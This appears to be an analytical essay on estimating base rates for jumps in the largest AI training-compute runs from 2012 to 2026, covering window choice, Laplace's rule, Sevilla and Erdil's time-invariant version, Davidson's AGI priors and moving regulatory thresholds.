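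2. If n projects arrive at random times within a period of length T, the last one arrives on average at T × n/(n + 1). With 15 months and 2.7 projects, that is 10.9 months from the start.
3. At one doubling every 3.5 months, 10.9 months allow just over three doublings, or growth of nearly 9x.
4. AlphaStar had used an estimated 28,000 petaflop/s-days, so the largest run by July 2020 might use upwards of 200,000.

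The largest run was GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020. It used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which the blogger Jones equates to a few days on one of the eight fastest supercomputers. The forecast of 200,000 petaflop/s-days, or 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, was 55 times too high. It was close to the figure for GPT-4, which came out almost three years after GPT-3.

Most of the error came from the starting point. The forecast used 28,000 petaflop/s-days for AlphaStar as the existing record, but the record was probably still AlphaGo Zero's 1,800. That alone makes the forecast 16 times too high. The remaining factor of 3.5 comes from growth, since the forecast assumed at least a 7x rise and the record only doubled.

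The assumption that each project uses more compute than the one before also made the forecast too high, though by less, because many notable projects do not set records. A participant in the session, reading the same chart, thought the record had been broken about once a year. With 1.25 record runs expected in 15 months, the formula puts the last of them at 8.3 months, which allows 2.4 doublings, or growth of about 5x. Starting from AlphaGo Zero, this gives about 9,400 petaflop/s-days, 2.6 times what GPT-3 used. That would have been a respectable forecast for a single run more than a year ahead, but few people in spring 2019 had reason to doubt the AlphaStar figure.

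Other Metaculus users made a similar mistake. In early 2019, 68 forecasters collectively gave a 70 percent chance that someone would train an AI with Avogadro's number of operations (about 6 × 10^23) before the end of the year. That was about four times AlphaGo Zero's total. Metaculus' *Will an AI be trained using an Avogadro's number of operations* (2019) resolved as no. By Epoch AI's figures, the first run above that level was Megatron-Turing NLG in October 2021. The resolution also implies that Metaculus did not accept the early AlphaStar estimate, which was about four times the threshold.

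### What happened by the end of 2023

Lyzhov's finding two years after the workshop, less than one doubling of the largest run in three years, bears directly on the 2x question.

By Lyzhov's figures, the record did not double in three years, so those years include two-year windows without a doubling, which most participants had thought unlikely. One such window starts on the day of the workshop, because GPT-3 was the only new record between spring 2019 and spring 2021, and Lyzhov put it at 1.5 times the previous one.

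No official answer to the three questions seems to be public. Metaculus kept its early AI questions on a separate subdomain and left many of them open. In 2021 someone who had written many of them promised to resolve up to 40 overdue questions within weeks, but had not done so a year and a half later. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) counted 34 resolved questions from a series on the subdomain in late 2019 and early 2020, and found no sign of bias in the forecasts. This is some evidence that the workshop's low figures do not reflect a general habit of these forecasters.

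The start of the period is also uncertain. The wording, "by 2024, will there have been", could include intervals that began before the question opened, but the participant who spoke of two and a half 32x rises evidently had in mind the five years from 2019. An answer can be computed from the record runs under both readings.

The answer to the 32x question is yes under any reading. The record for training compute grew 8x in the two years from GPT-3 to PaLM. Disputes about AlphaGo Zero don't affect this comparison, because both are language models whose training compute is fairly well estimated.

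**The 8x question.** The answer is also yes, though how clearly depends on which compute estimates are used. With OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, the record grew less than about twofold from spring 2019 to spring 2021. With Epoch AI's much lower estimate, AlphaStar became the record in late 2019 at 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and Megatron-Turing NLG was 7.8 times larger two years later. That falls short of 8x, but by much less than the error in either model's estimate.

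The answer to the 2x question depends on the starting date and on one old estimate. If intervals from before the workshop count, the answer is yes. AlphaGo Zero's record stood from October 2017 to October 2019, and on Epoch AI's lower figure, the record rose by only about a third between September 2016 and September 2018.

If the interval had to start after the workshop, the only candidates run from mid-2019 or a little earlier to 2021. Rounded to two digits, AlphaGo Zero used 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP and GPT-3 used 3.1 × 10^23, a rise of 1.9x, which falls short of doubling. In petaflop/s-days, the two runs used about 1,800 and 3,640, a rise of 2.02x, so rounding alone decides whether the record doubled. By Lyzhov's figure of 1.5x, it did not. With Epoch AI's lower figure for AlphaGo Zero, it clearly more than doubled, growing 36-fold over those two years.

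The participants were confident in fast growth because of an estimate that AlphaStar had used 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. If that estimate had been right, the answer would have been yes, because no run would have doubled that amount until GPT-4 in March 2023, more than four years later.

So the participants' median estimates were too low at 8x and 32x and may have been too low on the third question. The formula would have raised all three. However, the questions cover the same few years, and a single slow period would decide all of them, so they amount to little more than one test.

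A more accurate count in 2019 would have produced a worse forecast. With current figures and OpenAI's number for AlphaGo Zero, none of the five windows from 2012 to 2018 failed at 2x or 10x. The formula then gives a 0 percent chance of failure at those thresholds and 36 percent at 32x, where the true answer was yes. Growth was very fast in all the years the participants could count. Their count understated it, which brought their forecast closer to the slower growth that followed.

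Some of their inside views were more accurate. One scenario they listed was that the most valuable new experiments would need huge amounts of data rather than compute. They were thinking of GPT-2, the language model OpenAI had announced that February, and one of them added that models that learn from existing data were usually far cheaper to train than systems that learn by playing. This is close to what happened. Apart from AlphaStar, Epoch AI found no model on AlphaGo Zero's scale until Google's chatbot Meena in 2020, and the large models that came next were mostly GPT-style language models.

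### The same count from 2017 to 2026

Seven more years of data make it possible to repeat the participants' count on an almost entirely new period. The end of 2017 is a natural starting point because the workshop's last window had begun by then and AlphaGo Zero had just set its record. Year-end records from 2017 to 2026 give eight overlapping two-year windows.

The value for 2026 is the least certain. There are estimates for Grok 4 and Claude Mythos 5, and in October 2026 the New York Times put the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly an octillion (10^27) operations, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Growth in the table's last window is therefore 10x, 20x or 26x, depending on the source. All three figures are at least 10x and below 32x, so the choice of source does not affect the count.

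| Two years to the end of | Growth of the record | Growth with Epoch AI's lower AlphaGo Zero figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | none | 17x |
| 2020 | 1.9x | 36x |
| 2021 | 6.3x | 9.1x |
| 2022 | 8.1x | same |
| 2023 | 50x | same |
| 2024 | 20x | same |
| 2025 | 10x | same |
| 2026 | 10x to 26x | same |

The next table sets this count beside the workshop's and beside the workshop's five windows on current figures.

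| Threshold | 2012–2018, workshop's count | 2012–2018, current figures | 2017–2026 | 2017–2026, lower AlphaGo Zero figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| 8x | not counted | 5 of 5 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| 10x | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| 32x | 1 or 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

The new rates are close to the ones the participants wrote down: 75 percent against 80 at 2x, 50 against 60 at 10x, and 13 against 20 or 40 at 32x. Because nobody can reproduce the 2019 count, the agreement is probably luck. The comparison with the third column is more informative. The share of windows with a 32x rise fell from four in five to one in eight, a large change in the base rate even for such small samples.

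Several of the new entries are close to a threshold. The window ending in 2020 fails at 2x only because of the rounding already described; if it passed, the count would be 7 of 8. The window ending in 2022 passes 8x by less than one percent. Growth from Gemini 1.0 Ultra to Grok 4 is exactly 10x in rounded figures, so if Grok 4 used slightly less compute than Epoch AI estimates, the window ending in 2025 would no longer pass 10x. If Epoch AI's higher figure for FLAN is right, the record at the end of 2021 doubles, the window ending in 2021 passes 10x, and the window ending in 2023 shrinks from 50x to 25x. No window since 2017 would then contain a 32x rise.

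None of these corrections removes the pattern in time. The first four windows fall short of 10x and the last four reach it. If the eight outcomes were independent, four failures and four successes could occur in 70 different orders, only two of which separate them completely. Some clustering is inevitable because neighbouring windows share a year of growth. Still, a forecaster who treats "4 of 8" as an even chance for the next two years is averaging a slow period, in which no window reached 10x, with a fast one, in which all of them did.

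With the lower AlphaGo Zero figure, the windows that fall short of 10x are again consecutive, ending in 2021 and 2022. Every window in that column at least doubles, partly because of where the count starts. The only window that fails to double on those figures, from the end of 2016 to the end of 2018, is just too early to be counted.

With the longer record, a forecaster can also use the reference class that the participant suggested in 2019. From the end of 2012 to the end of 2026, there are ten five-year periods starting at a year's end. Five of them contain a two-year window without a doubling, or four if GPT-3 counts as having doubled AlphaGo Zero's compute. Epoch AI's lower figure for AlphaGo Zero also gives four, though not the same four. A forecaster who knew only this would give the 2x question a probability of 40 to 50 percent, somewhat higher than the 36 percent from the workshop's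 count and about twice what the participants said.

Five of the ten periods contain a window that falls short of 2x, all because of the same slow spell after 2016 or 2017. The other five are the two earliest and the three latest. With OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero, six of the ten periods contain a window that falls short of 8x. Every period except 2012 to 2017 contains one that falls short of 32x.

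## Choosing the window, the starting year and the size of jump

Forecasters may use "jump" to mean that the compute record grew by some factor within a fixed window, that one record run was much larger than the one it replaced, or that compute grew faster than its trend. The same event often counts as a jump under one definition but not another, so the base rate depends on which definition the forecaster uses.

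### Three meanings of a jump

PaLM set the record in April 2022 with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and GPT-4 broke it in March 2023 with 2.1 × 10^25, an 8.4x increase in 11 months.

Under the fixed-window definition, whether a window contains a large jump depends on where it ends. In a two-year window that closes the day before GPT-4's release, GPT-3 holds the record at the start and PaLM at the end, so the record grows 8.1x, short of 10x. In a two-year window that closes one day later, it grows 68x, exceeding even 32x.

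If a jump is the step from one record to the next, GPT-4's 8.4x was the second largest of the 17 since 2012, behind AlphaGo Zero's 24x. The median step was 3.5x. Only AlphaGo Zero's step reached 10x, but 9 of 13 two-year windows did, because a window can include several smaller steps. Between August 2021 and April 2022, for example, steps of 2.3x, 1.2x and 2.5x raised the record almost sevenfold. Steps also have no fixed length, since some records stood for two months and one stood for 31.

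Company announcements usually compare a training run only with the company's own earlier runs. According to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI said that it built GPT-6 Astra on its largest-ever training run, using more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. OpenAI's largest earlier run with a published compute estimate is GPT-4.5, at 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so a run could be OpenAI's largest with less than half the compute of xAI's Grok 4.

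The third definition compares growth with a trend. Epoch AI extended a line from GPT-3 to March 2023 and got 10^25 FLOP at growth of 4x a year and 3 × 10^25 at 5x. GPT-4 falls between the two, so by this measure it was not unusual. But growth of 5x a year from PaLM would have given only a 4.4x increase in 11 months, and GPT-4's increase was nearly twice that. The two results differ because PaLM was behind the trend. At 5x a year from GPT-3, the record would have been about 6 × 10^24 by April 2022, more than twice what PaLM used, so GPT-4's jump from PaLM included a return to the trend.

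Comparing growth with a trend helps show whether the pace has changed. It is less useful for a base rate, because about half the windows will lie above a trend line fitted to the same years, however fast compute is growing. The fixed-window definition is the right one for a question about tenfold growth in two years.

### From a growth rate to a chance

If the record grows by a constant factor g each year, it grows by a factor of g^w in w years. At 5x a year, it grows 25x in two years. The table shows the constant yearly growth required for each jump.

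| Jump | Within one year | Within two years | Within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 2.0x a year | 1.4x a year | 1.3x a year |
| 10x | 10x a year | 3.2x a year | 2.2x a year |
| 32x | 32x a year | 5.7x a year | 3.2x a year |

At exactly 5x a year, the record would take about 17 months to grow tenfold and 26 months to grow 32x, so every two-year window would contain a 10x jump but none would contain a 32x jump. Epoch AI estimates growth of 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4x to 6x. That interval implies growth of 16x to 36x in two years, so the 32x threshold is within the uncertainty about the trend.

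Real growth is uneven, and a calculation that allows for this gives a probability where steady growth gives only yes or no. Take the base-10 logarithm of each year's growth, so that a tenfold rise counts as 1, a doubling as 0.30 and no growth as 0. Let m be the average of these yearly values and s their standard deviation, a measure of how far they typically stray from the average. If the yearly values follow a normal distribution and one year's value has no bearing on the next, growth over w years has an average of m × w and a standard deviation of s × √w. The chance that the record grows at least k-fold is then

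P = 1 − Φ((log k − m × w) / (s × √w))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.

The year-end records from 2012 to 2026 give 14 yearly values. The lowest is 0, in 2018, 2019 and 2024, and the highest is 1.38, in 2017. With Claude Mythos 5 as the record for 2026, m is 0.67, or growth of 4.6x a year, and s is 0.52. Over two years the average is 1.33 and the standard deviation is 0.73. For a tenfold rise, log k is 1, so the fraction inside the brackets is (1 − 1.33) / 0.73, or −0.46, and the chance is 68 percent. The same steps give 92 percent for 2x and 41 percent for 32x.

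If we use only the nine yearly values since the end of 2017, m falls to 0.43 and s to 0.46, and the chance of a tenfold rise in two years drops to 42 percent.

When the threshold equals average growth over the window, the formula gives 50 percent whatever the spread. The spread matters more as the threshold moves away from the average. For example, growth averaging 5x a year yields 25x in two years, which falls short of 32x, but with a spread of 0.52 the chance of reaching 32x is 44 percent, compared with zero if growth were steady.

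The assumptions are only roughly true. The record cannot fall, but a normal distribution with these values gives about a 10 percent chance of negative growth in any year. The years also aren't independent, since fast years clustered at the start of the series and slow ones in the middle. This makes long windows vary more than the formula predicts, with a standard deviation of 1.00 for three-year windows instead of 0.89.

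### The grid

Counting windows does not require assuming a shape for the distribution. The next table shows how many windows reached each threshold, for three window lengths and three starting years. Each window runs from the end of one calendar year to the end of a later one. The choice between Grok 4 and Claude Mythos 5 as the record for 2026 affects only the one-year counts at 2x.

| Counting from the end of | Window | At least 2x | At least 10x | At least 32x |
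|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1 year | 9 or 10 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| 2012 | 2 years | 11 of 13 | 9 of 13 | 5 of 13 |
| 2012 | 3 years | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 2017 | 1 year | 4 or 5 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| 2017 | 2 years | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| 2017 | 3 years | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| 2020 | 1 year | 4 or 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 2020 | 2 years | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
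| 2020 | 3 years | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

For two-year windows since 2012, the counts are 85, 69 and 38 percent, close to the formula's 92, 68 and 41. This agreement checks only the formula's shape, since both use the same 14 years. They differ more at the edges of the grid. For a tenfold rise in one year, the formula gives 26 percent and the count gives 36 percent, because yearly growth tends to be either very large or close to zero.

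A count of zero also doesn't mean the event is impossible. No calendar year since 2012 contains a 32x rise, but the twelve months from mid-2015 to mid-2016 do. The training compute record rose 34x in that time, from Google's Seq2Seq translation model to AlphaGo Lee.

### Why short windows are noisy and long ones scarce

New records have arrived about every nine months on average, so a one-year window typically contains one or two and sometimes none. The result then depends heavily on whether a release fell just before or just after a window boundary.

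Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023. If it had waited until January, GPT-4 would have held the record at the end of 2023, growth over 2023 would have been 8.4x instead of 20x, and growth over 2024 would have been 2.4x instead of none. The year 2023 would no longer have counted as a jump of 10x or more, and 2024 would have counted as a jump of 2x or more, even though companies would have used the same amount of compute.

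A delay like that shifts a factor of 2.4x in growth from one window to the next, however long the windows are. On a logarithmic scale, 2.4x is more than half of an average year's growth in this series but less than a fifth of an average three years' growth. The shift therefore matters less for longer windows, though it can still move one across a threshold it was close to.

The choice of month has a similar effect. Measured from December to December, 2023 and 2025 are the only one-year windows since the end of 2017 that contain a tenfold rise. Measured from mid-year to mid-year, no one-year window since 2018 contains one, and the largest rise is 8.4x. Two-year windows are less sensitive to the choice of month. Over the whole record, 9 of 12 mid-year windows reach 10x, compared with 9 of 13 year-end windows.

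The record is also noisy because the share of the industry's compute that one company puts into one model varies. By Kumar and Manning's figures, the largest run used 46 percent of all compute spent training notable models in 2020, 15 percent in 2022 and 10 percent in 2024. When the share falls from 46 to 10 percent, total training compute has to grow 4.6x for the largest run to stay the same size. The record can therefore stall while the total grows steadily, then leap when a company concentrates its chips again.

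Three-year windows smooth out much of this, but only four fit into 14 years without overlapping. The seven windows in the table that reach 32x form two unbroken runs, those ending in 2015 to 2018 and those ending in 2023 to 2025, so they are better described as two fast periods than as seven successes.

### The starting year

Average growth to December 2026 varies a good deal with the record run at which the count begins.

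| Count begins with | Date | Growth per year if Grok 4 still holds the record | Growth per year with Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised feature learner | Jul 2012 | 4.2x | 4.4x |
| GNMT | Sep 2016 | 3.0x | 3.3x |
| AlphaGo Zero | Oct 2017 | 2.4x | 2.7x |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1x | 3.6x |
| PaLM | Apr 2022 | 3.1x | 3.8x |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 2.3x | 3.0x |

A tenfold rise in two years requires steady growth of 3.2x a year. Average growth since AlphaGo Zero is below that rate under either estimate for 2026. Average growth since GPT-3 is just below it when measured to Grok 4 and above it when measured to Claude Mythos 5.

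Starting a count from an unusually large run makes later growth look slow. With Grok 4 as the final record, growth averages 3.4x a year if the count starts the day before AlphaGo Zero appeared, when GNMT still held the record, and 2.4x if it starts one day later. Adopting Epoch AI's low figure for AlphaGo Zero has the same effect as starting a day earlier, because it removes the peak. Starting after the pause that followed AlphaGo Zero also raises the average, from 2.4x to 3.2x, because the record was the same at the end of 2019 as at the end of 2017 and the same total growth is spread over two fewer years.

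The starting year matters less when the trend covers more models. Epoch AI fitted growth trends to the ten largest models at a time and got much the same estimates for starting years from 2017 to 2019. But growth among the top models can differ widely from growth in the record. Epoch AI estimates that training compute among the top five language models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. The record has risen about 1,600-fold since GPT-3, or 4,200-fold if Claude Mythos 5 is included.

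The starting year also changes the grid, but not in one direction. The share of two-year windows with a tenfold rise is 69 percent counting from 2012, 50 percent from 2017 and 80 percent from 2020. Starting in 2012 uses all the data from the fast era. A forecaster who thinks that developers had been catching up with available hardware until about 2017, and could not do so again, would start in 2017. Starting in 2020 is perhaps the easiest to defend, because every record run since GPT-3 has been a language model, but it leaves only five two-year windows. The forecaster should choose the year before counting, because the results differ so much that she could easily find a reason to pick the one she likes.

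### Fixed thresholds and thresholds that move

A jump is a ratio, but many questions about compute concern a fixed level, such as whether anyone will train a model with more than 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2028. To use the grid, a forecaster has to divide that level by the current record. The 10^28 level is 20 times Grok 4's compute but 7.7 times the estimate for Claude Mythos 5. Of the 13 two-year windows since 2012, 7 reached 20x, one of them exactly, and 10 reached 7.7x. Most of the uncertainty in this case is about the size of the current record.

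Lawmakers choosing a compute threshold face the same distinction. Kumar and Manning forecast how many models fixed and moving thresholds would cover. They expected total AI compute to grow about 4.1x a year. To get this figure, they averaged a published forecast of 3.4x with the 6.3x a year by which total training compute grew from 2017 to 2023, giving the forecast three times as much weight. They assigned 40 percent of total AI compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

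Kumar and Manning then gave the largest run in each year a random share of that year's training compute, between 5 and 50 percent. They divided training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern since 2017, in which models within a factor of ten of the largest account for roughly 90 percent. They drew models from each size range until the compute ran out, repeated the procedure 1,000 times, and reported the median results.

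| End of | Above 10^25 FLOP, in total | Above 10^26, in total | Above 10^27, in total | Released that year within 10x of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 0 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 2 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 10 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 27 | 15 |

The totals above the fixed levels grow by more each year, while the count of models near the record barely changes. That count is about as stable at other distances from the record, with medians of 6 to 8 models a year within about 3x and 20 to 24 within about 32x.

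Only the medians are steady, though. Kumar and Manning checked their model against past counts of models within 10x of the record, which were 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. All four counts fell inside the model's 90 percent intervals, but those intervals were as wide as 5 to 35. Using the same cut-off, Epoch AI found a median of 3 such models a year since 2010 and projected 11 a year by 2030, with a plausible range of 3 to 56. A regulator planning staff for a moving threshold could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

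A moving threshold also changes in steps. In Kumar and Manning's example, regulators reset the threshold every three months to a tenth of the largest run so far. At the start of 2025 the record was Gemini 1.0 Ultra's 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold would have been 5 × 10^24. Grok 3 appeared in February, which would have raised the threshold to 3.5 × 10^25 from April. A new model the size of GPT-4 would have been covered in March and exempt in April. By autumn 2025, after Grok 4, a new model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which Epoch AI estimates at 3.8 × 10^25, would also have been exempt.

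Suppose a company subject to such a rule plans a model with a fifth of the current record's compute and expects to release it in a year. The rule will cover the model unless the record more than doubles first. The relevant entry is 2x in one year, which happened in 9 or 10 of 14 years. This entry is the most sensitive to release dates, so the company would be unwise to rely on it.

### Matching the count to the question

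A regulator who reviews a threshold every two years should use the two-year rows, even though the three-year rows look smoother. The regulator's decision also determines the size of the jump, which the forecaster expresses as a multiple of today's record. The forecaster needs a reason for choosing the starting year that does not depend on the result.

She should then report the whole grid and mark the entry that matches her question. For a tenfold rise in the two years from the end of 2026, the entries are 9 of 13, 4 of 8 and 4 of 5. "Between 50 and 80 percent, depending on the starting year" is a more honest summary than any one of them. The neighbouring entries also show a reader how much the answer depends on the exact wording of the question. Counting from 2017, the share for two-year windows falls from 4 in 8 at 10x to 1 in 8 at 32x, so the share at 20x would be somewhere between those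 two and would depend on one or two windows near the threshold.

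## How much a few record runs can tell

The figures between 50 and 80 percent for a tenfold rise in two years have wide margins of error because each comes from only 5 to 13 windows, and a few companies produced all the record runs behind them.

### The range around a fraction

Suppose the forecaster starts with no opinion about p, the long-run share of windows that contain a jump, and treats every value from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. She then counts S jumps in N windows and weights each value of p by how probable it makes that count. The weight is proportional to

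p^S × (1 − p)^(N − S)

The average of p under these weights is (S + 1)/(N + 2). The 2019 workshop counted three tenfold jumps in five windows, which gives 4/7, or 57 percent. The middle 90 percent of the weight runs from about 27 to 85 percent, so five windows can rule out only very low and very high rates.

Even this range is too narrow, because the formula treats the windows as independent. The five windows from 2012 to 2018 overlap, and only three fit into the period without sharing a year. Two jumps in three windows would give an average of 60 percent and a range of about 25 to 90 percent.

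The next table repeats the calculation for tenfold jumps in two years, using the year-end records up to 2026.

| Counting from the end of | All windows | Estimate and 90% range | Separate windows only | Estimate and 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 9 of 13 | 67% (46–85%) | 5 of 7 | 67% (40–89%) |
| 2017 | 4 of 8 | 50% (25–75%) | 2 of 4 | 50% (19–81%) |
| 2020 | 4 of 5 | 71% (42–94%) | 2 of 3 | 60% (25–90%) |

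Overlapping windows add some information, so the right range lies somewhere between the two columns. All six ranges contain every estimate in the table, so the differences between starting years could easily be due to chance. With samples this small, a single window can change an estimate a lot. If Grok 4 still holds the record and used slightly less compute than Epoch AI estimates, the last separate window falls short of 10x, and the bottom right estimate drops from 60 to 40 percent.

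For a single yes-or-no forecast, only the average of the plausible success rates matters. Their range affects how much the forecaster should update on new data, and it also affects forecasts that cover several windows. At the 2x threshold, the workshop's count was 4 in 5. If the true success rate was 80 percent, the chance of at least one failure in two windows was 36 percent. Averaging over all the rates that fit the count gives 46 percent.

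### Laplace's rule and the problem of time

The estimate (S + 1)/(N + 2) is Laplace's rule of succession. Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed it to estimate how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the past N days. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count, which keeps a small sample from producing an estimate of 0 or 100 percent.

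Laplace's rule needs separate trials, like coin tosses, but a record can jump at any moment. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, use an invented example to show the problem this causes. Seismologists have seen no earthquake in ten years and want to estimate the chance of another ten quiet years. One of them treats the decade as a single trial and gets 2/3. A colleague uses ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52 percent. They disagree because, before seeing any data, the first gave a quiet decade a 50 percent chance and the second gave it a 1 in 11 chance.

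Sevilla and Erdil's version assumes that events arrive at random at a constant average rate of λ a year, rather than in separate trials. The forecaster needs a prior for λ, and Sevilla and Erdil choose one proportional to 1/λ because it stays the same whether she measures time in months or centuries. After S events in T years, her belief about λ follows a gamma distribution with shape S and rate T. The chance of no events in the next t years is e^(−λt) for a given λ, and averaging over the distribution gives (1 + t/T)^(−S).

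With S = 0, that formula makes a quiet stretch certain, so Sevilla and Erdil add one virtual event. The chance of at least one event in the next t years becomes

P = 1 − (1 + t/T)^(−(S + 1))

If the forecaster began the observation period at the first event, she uses S as the exponent instead, because a period chosen that way was bound to contain an event.

Five steps in the compute record since July 2012 are too large to be estimation error alone: AlphaGo Fan, AlphaGo Lee, AlphaGo Zero, GPT-4 and Grok 3, each more than about 4.7x. That is five events in 14.4 years, so the chance of at least one more in the next two years is

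1 − (1 + 2/14.4)^(−6) = 54 percent

Laplace's original rule gives 60 percent with yearly trials and 56 percent with two-year trials. The gap is small because, as Sevilla and Erdil note, the methods roughly agree once there are three or more events.

They agree much less about rare events. Only one step, AlphaGo Zero's, reached 10x, and the formula gives a 23 percent chance of another in two years, or 18 percent if the forecaster starts the observation period at AlphaGo Zero. No step has reached 30x, so S = 0 and the formula gives 12 percent. It gives the same 12 percent for a 1,000x or a millionfold step, because neither of those has happened either. The formula ignores the size of the step, so anyone who uses it for an unprecedented event has to take size into account herself.

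### What counts as a trial, and when the trials began

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) worked out how to supply it. He wanted to estimate the probability that, by the end of 2036, someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. Nobody had developed AGI, so every trial so far counted as a failure.

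Laplace's rule, with yearly trials starting at the field's founding conference in 1956, gave 20 percent. Davidson thought that too high because the rule implies a 50 percent chance of success in the first year and 91 percent within ten years, which is absurd for an ambitious research project. The ten-year figure also changes with the length of a trial, to 83 percent with two-year trials and 99 percent with monthly ones.

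He therefore replaced Laplace's fixed starting point with four inputs: the date when trials began, the definition of a trial, the probability of success on the first trial, and the number of virtual successes, which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, there are v virtual successes and n trials have failed, the chance that the next one succeeds is

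1 / (N + n/v)

Davidson chose a central first-trial probability of 1 in 300 a year by considering how long other ambitious research efforts had taken. With one virtual success and 64 failed years by 2020, the chance of success is 1/364 for the next year and about 4 percent over 16 years. Laplace's rule is the case with a first-trial probability of 1/2 and one virtual success.

Changing the other inputs moved the result by a factor of several.

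| One trial is | Chance of AGI by 2036, central first-trial probability | High first-trial probability | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| A fixed percentage increase in the total years worked by AI researchers | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| A fixed percentage increase in compute | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The estimates in the lower rows are higher because Davidson expected researcher numbers and compute to grow fast, which means more trials in the same 16 years. A later start raises the estimate because it leaves fewer failures to count.

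A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a summary of Davidson's report, called the framework useless because nobody can identify a clear-cut first trial. Davidson accepted that a constant chance per trial was unrealistic. He compared his model with one in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades the two models' yearly chances agreed within a factor of 2. He concluded that the answer depends far more on the inputs than on the form of the model, though he said other models might differ more.

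Large compute jumps have happened several times, so the prior matters less in forecasting them than in forecasting AGI, but it still matters somewhat. A forecaster who had expected a large jump in one year out of ten, and gave that belief the weight of one virtual success, would estimate a 25 percent chance per year after seeing five jumps in 14 years. Laplace's rule gives 38 percent from the same record.

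The starting date has a modest effect on the chance of a large step in two years, which is 54 percent counting from 2012, 45 percent from the day after AlphaGo Zero's release, and 55 percent from GPT-3. The definition of a trial matters more. If each record run is a trial, 5 of 17 were large, and Laplace's rule gives the next one a 32 percent chance of being large. The two-year forecast is then 32 percent if the forecaster expects one record run in that time and 75 percent if they expect four. At the average pace since 2012 there would be two or three, but Grok 4's record has already stood for 17 months by published estimates.

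### A handful of companies

All of these formulas assume that the events are independent, at least once the underlying rate is known. But Google, which has owned DeepMind since 2014, produced nine of the 18 record runs. DeepMind produced three of the five large steps, all with versions of one Go program released within two years. Counting the AlphaGo project as a single event leaves three events in 14.4 years and lowers the estimated chance of another large step in two years from 54 to 41 percent.

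Jumps and failures at separate companies also come in clusters because they have common causes. Most of the companies buy chips from Nvidia, so a shortage or a better chip reaches them all at about the same time. Their investors read the same news. A company that sees a rival successfully train a much larger model has a reason to try it too, and a disappointing run can make every board more cautious.

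In survey statistics, n observations in which every pair has correlation r give as much information about the long-run average as n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. Seven separate two-year windows with a correlation of 0.3 would count as 2.5 independent windows. The 0.3 is only an illustration, because the record is too short to measure the correlation.

A large jump can also make another one less likely for a while, because a run that far exceeds the previous record is harder to beat. No run exceeded AlphaGo Zero's compute for 31 months, and since 2022 the record has alternated between big years (20x in 2023, 10x in 2025) and years with little or no growth. Over all 14 years, the correlation between one year's growth and the next is about zero, but the years may still be dependent, because quiet years after big ones could offset the effect of clusters that last several years.

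The large steps also look clustered, but five events are too few to show whether they are. Three came between October 2015 and October 2017, then none for more than five years, then two within two years. If five events arrived at random over 14.4 years, any particular wait would have a 15 percent chance of being as long as that gap, and at least one such wait among five would be more likely than not. A forecaster who assumes clusters is therefore relying on what she knows about companies and chips.

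### When the source of growth changes

Clusters are harder to handle because it isn't clear when one has ended. The year-end record grew about 12x a year from 2012 to 2017, 1.7x a year from 2017 to 2022, and between 3.8x and 4.8x a year since then, depending on the estimate for 2026. The gap between the first two rates is about two and a half times what chance alone would typically produce if every year came from the same distribution. That would be fairly strong evidence of a change if the dividing dates had been chosen in advance, but they were chosen because of the slow spell.

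There are reasons apart from the numbers to believe the change is real. DeepMind could use as many chips as it liked to generate more self-play games, while language models depended on existing text and started so far below the record that it barely moved until they caught up. Developers then added reinforcement learning to language models, which at first made smaller runs more attractive.

Like self-play, this latest method has the model produce its own practice material, so developers can use more chips without running out of text. By that argument, 2015 to 2017 might be a better guide to the next few years than 2020 to 2022. Other analysts leave the AlphaGo models out of their trends. Only one two-year window, from the end of 2024 to the end of 2026, falls entirely within the new period, and the record grew 10x to 26x during it.

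A forecaster can roughly estimate the chance of another change. If there have been two since 2012, Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives a 32 percent chance of at least one more within two years. If that change led to another period like 2017 to 2022, when no two-year window reached 10x, allowing for it would lower a 71 percent estimate for a tenfold rise to about 50 percent. But the change could equally well speed up growth, and two changes with uncertain dates are weak evidence for any rate.

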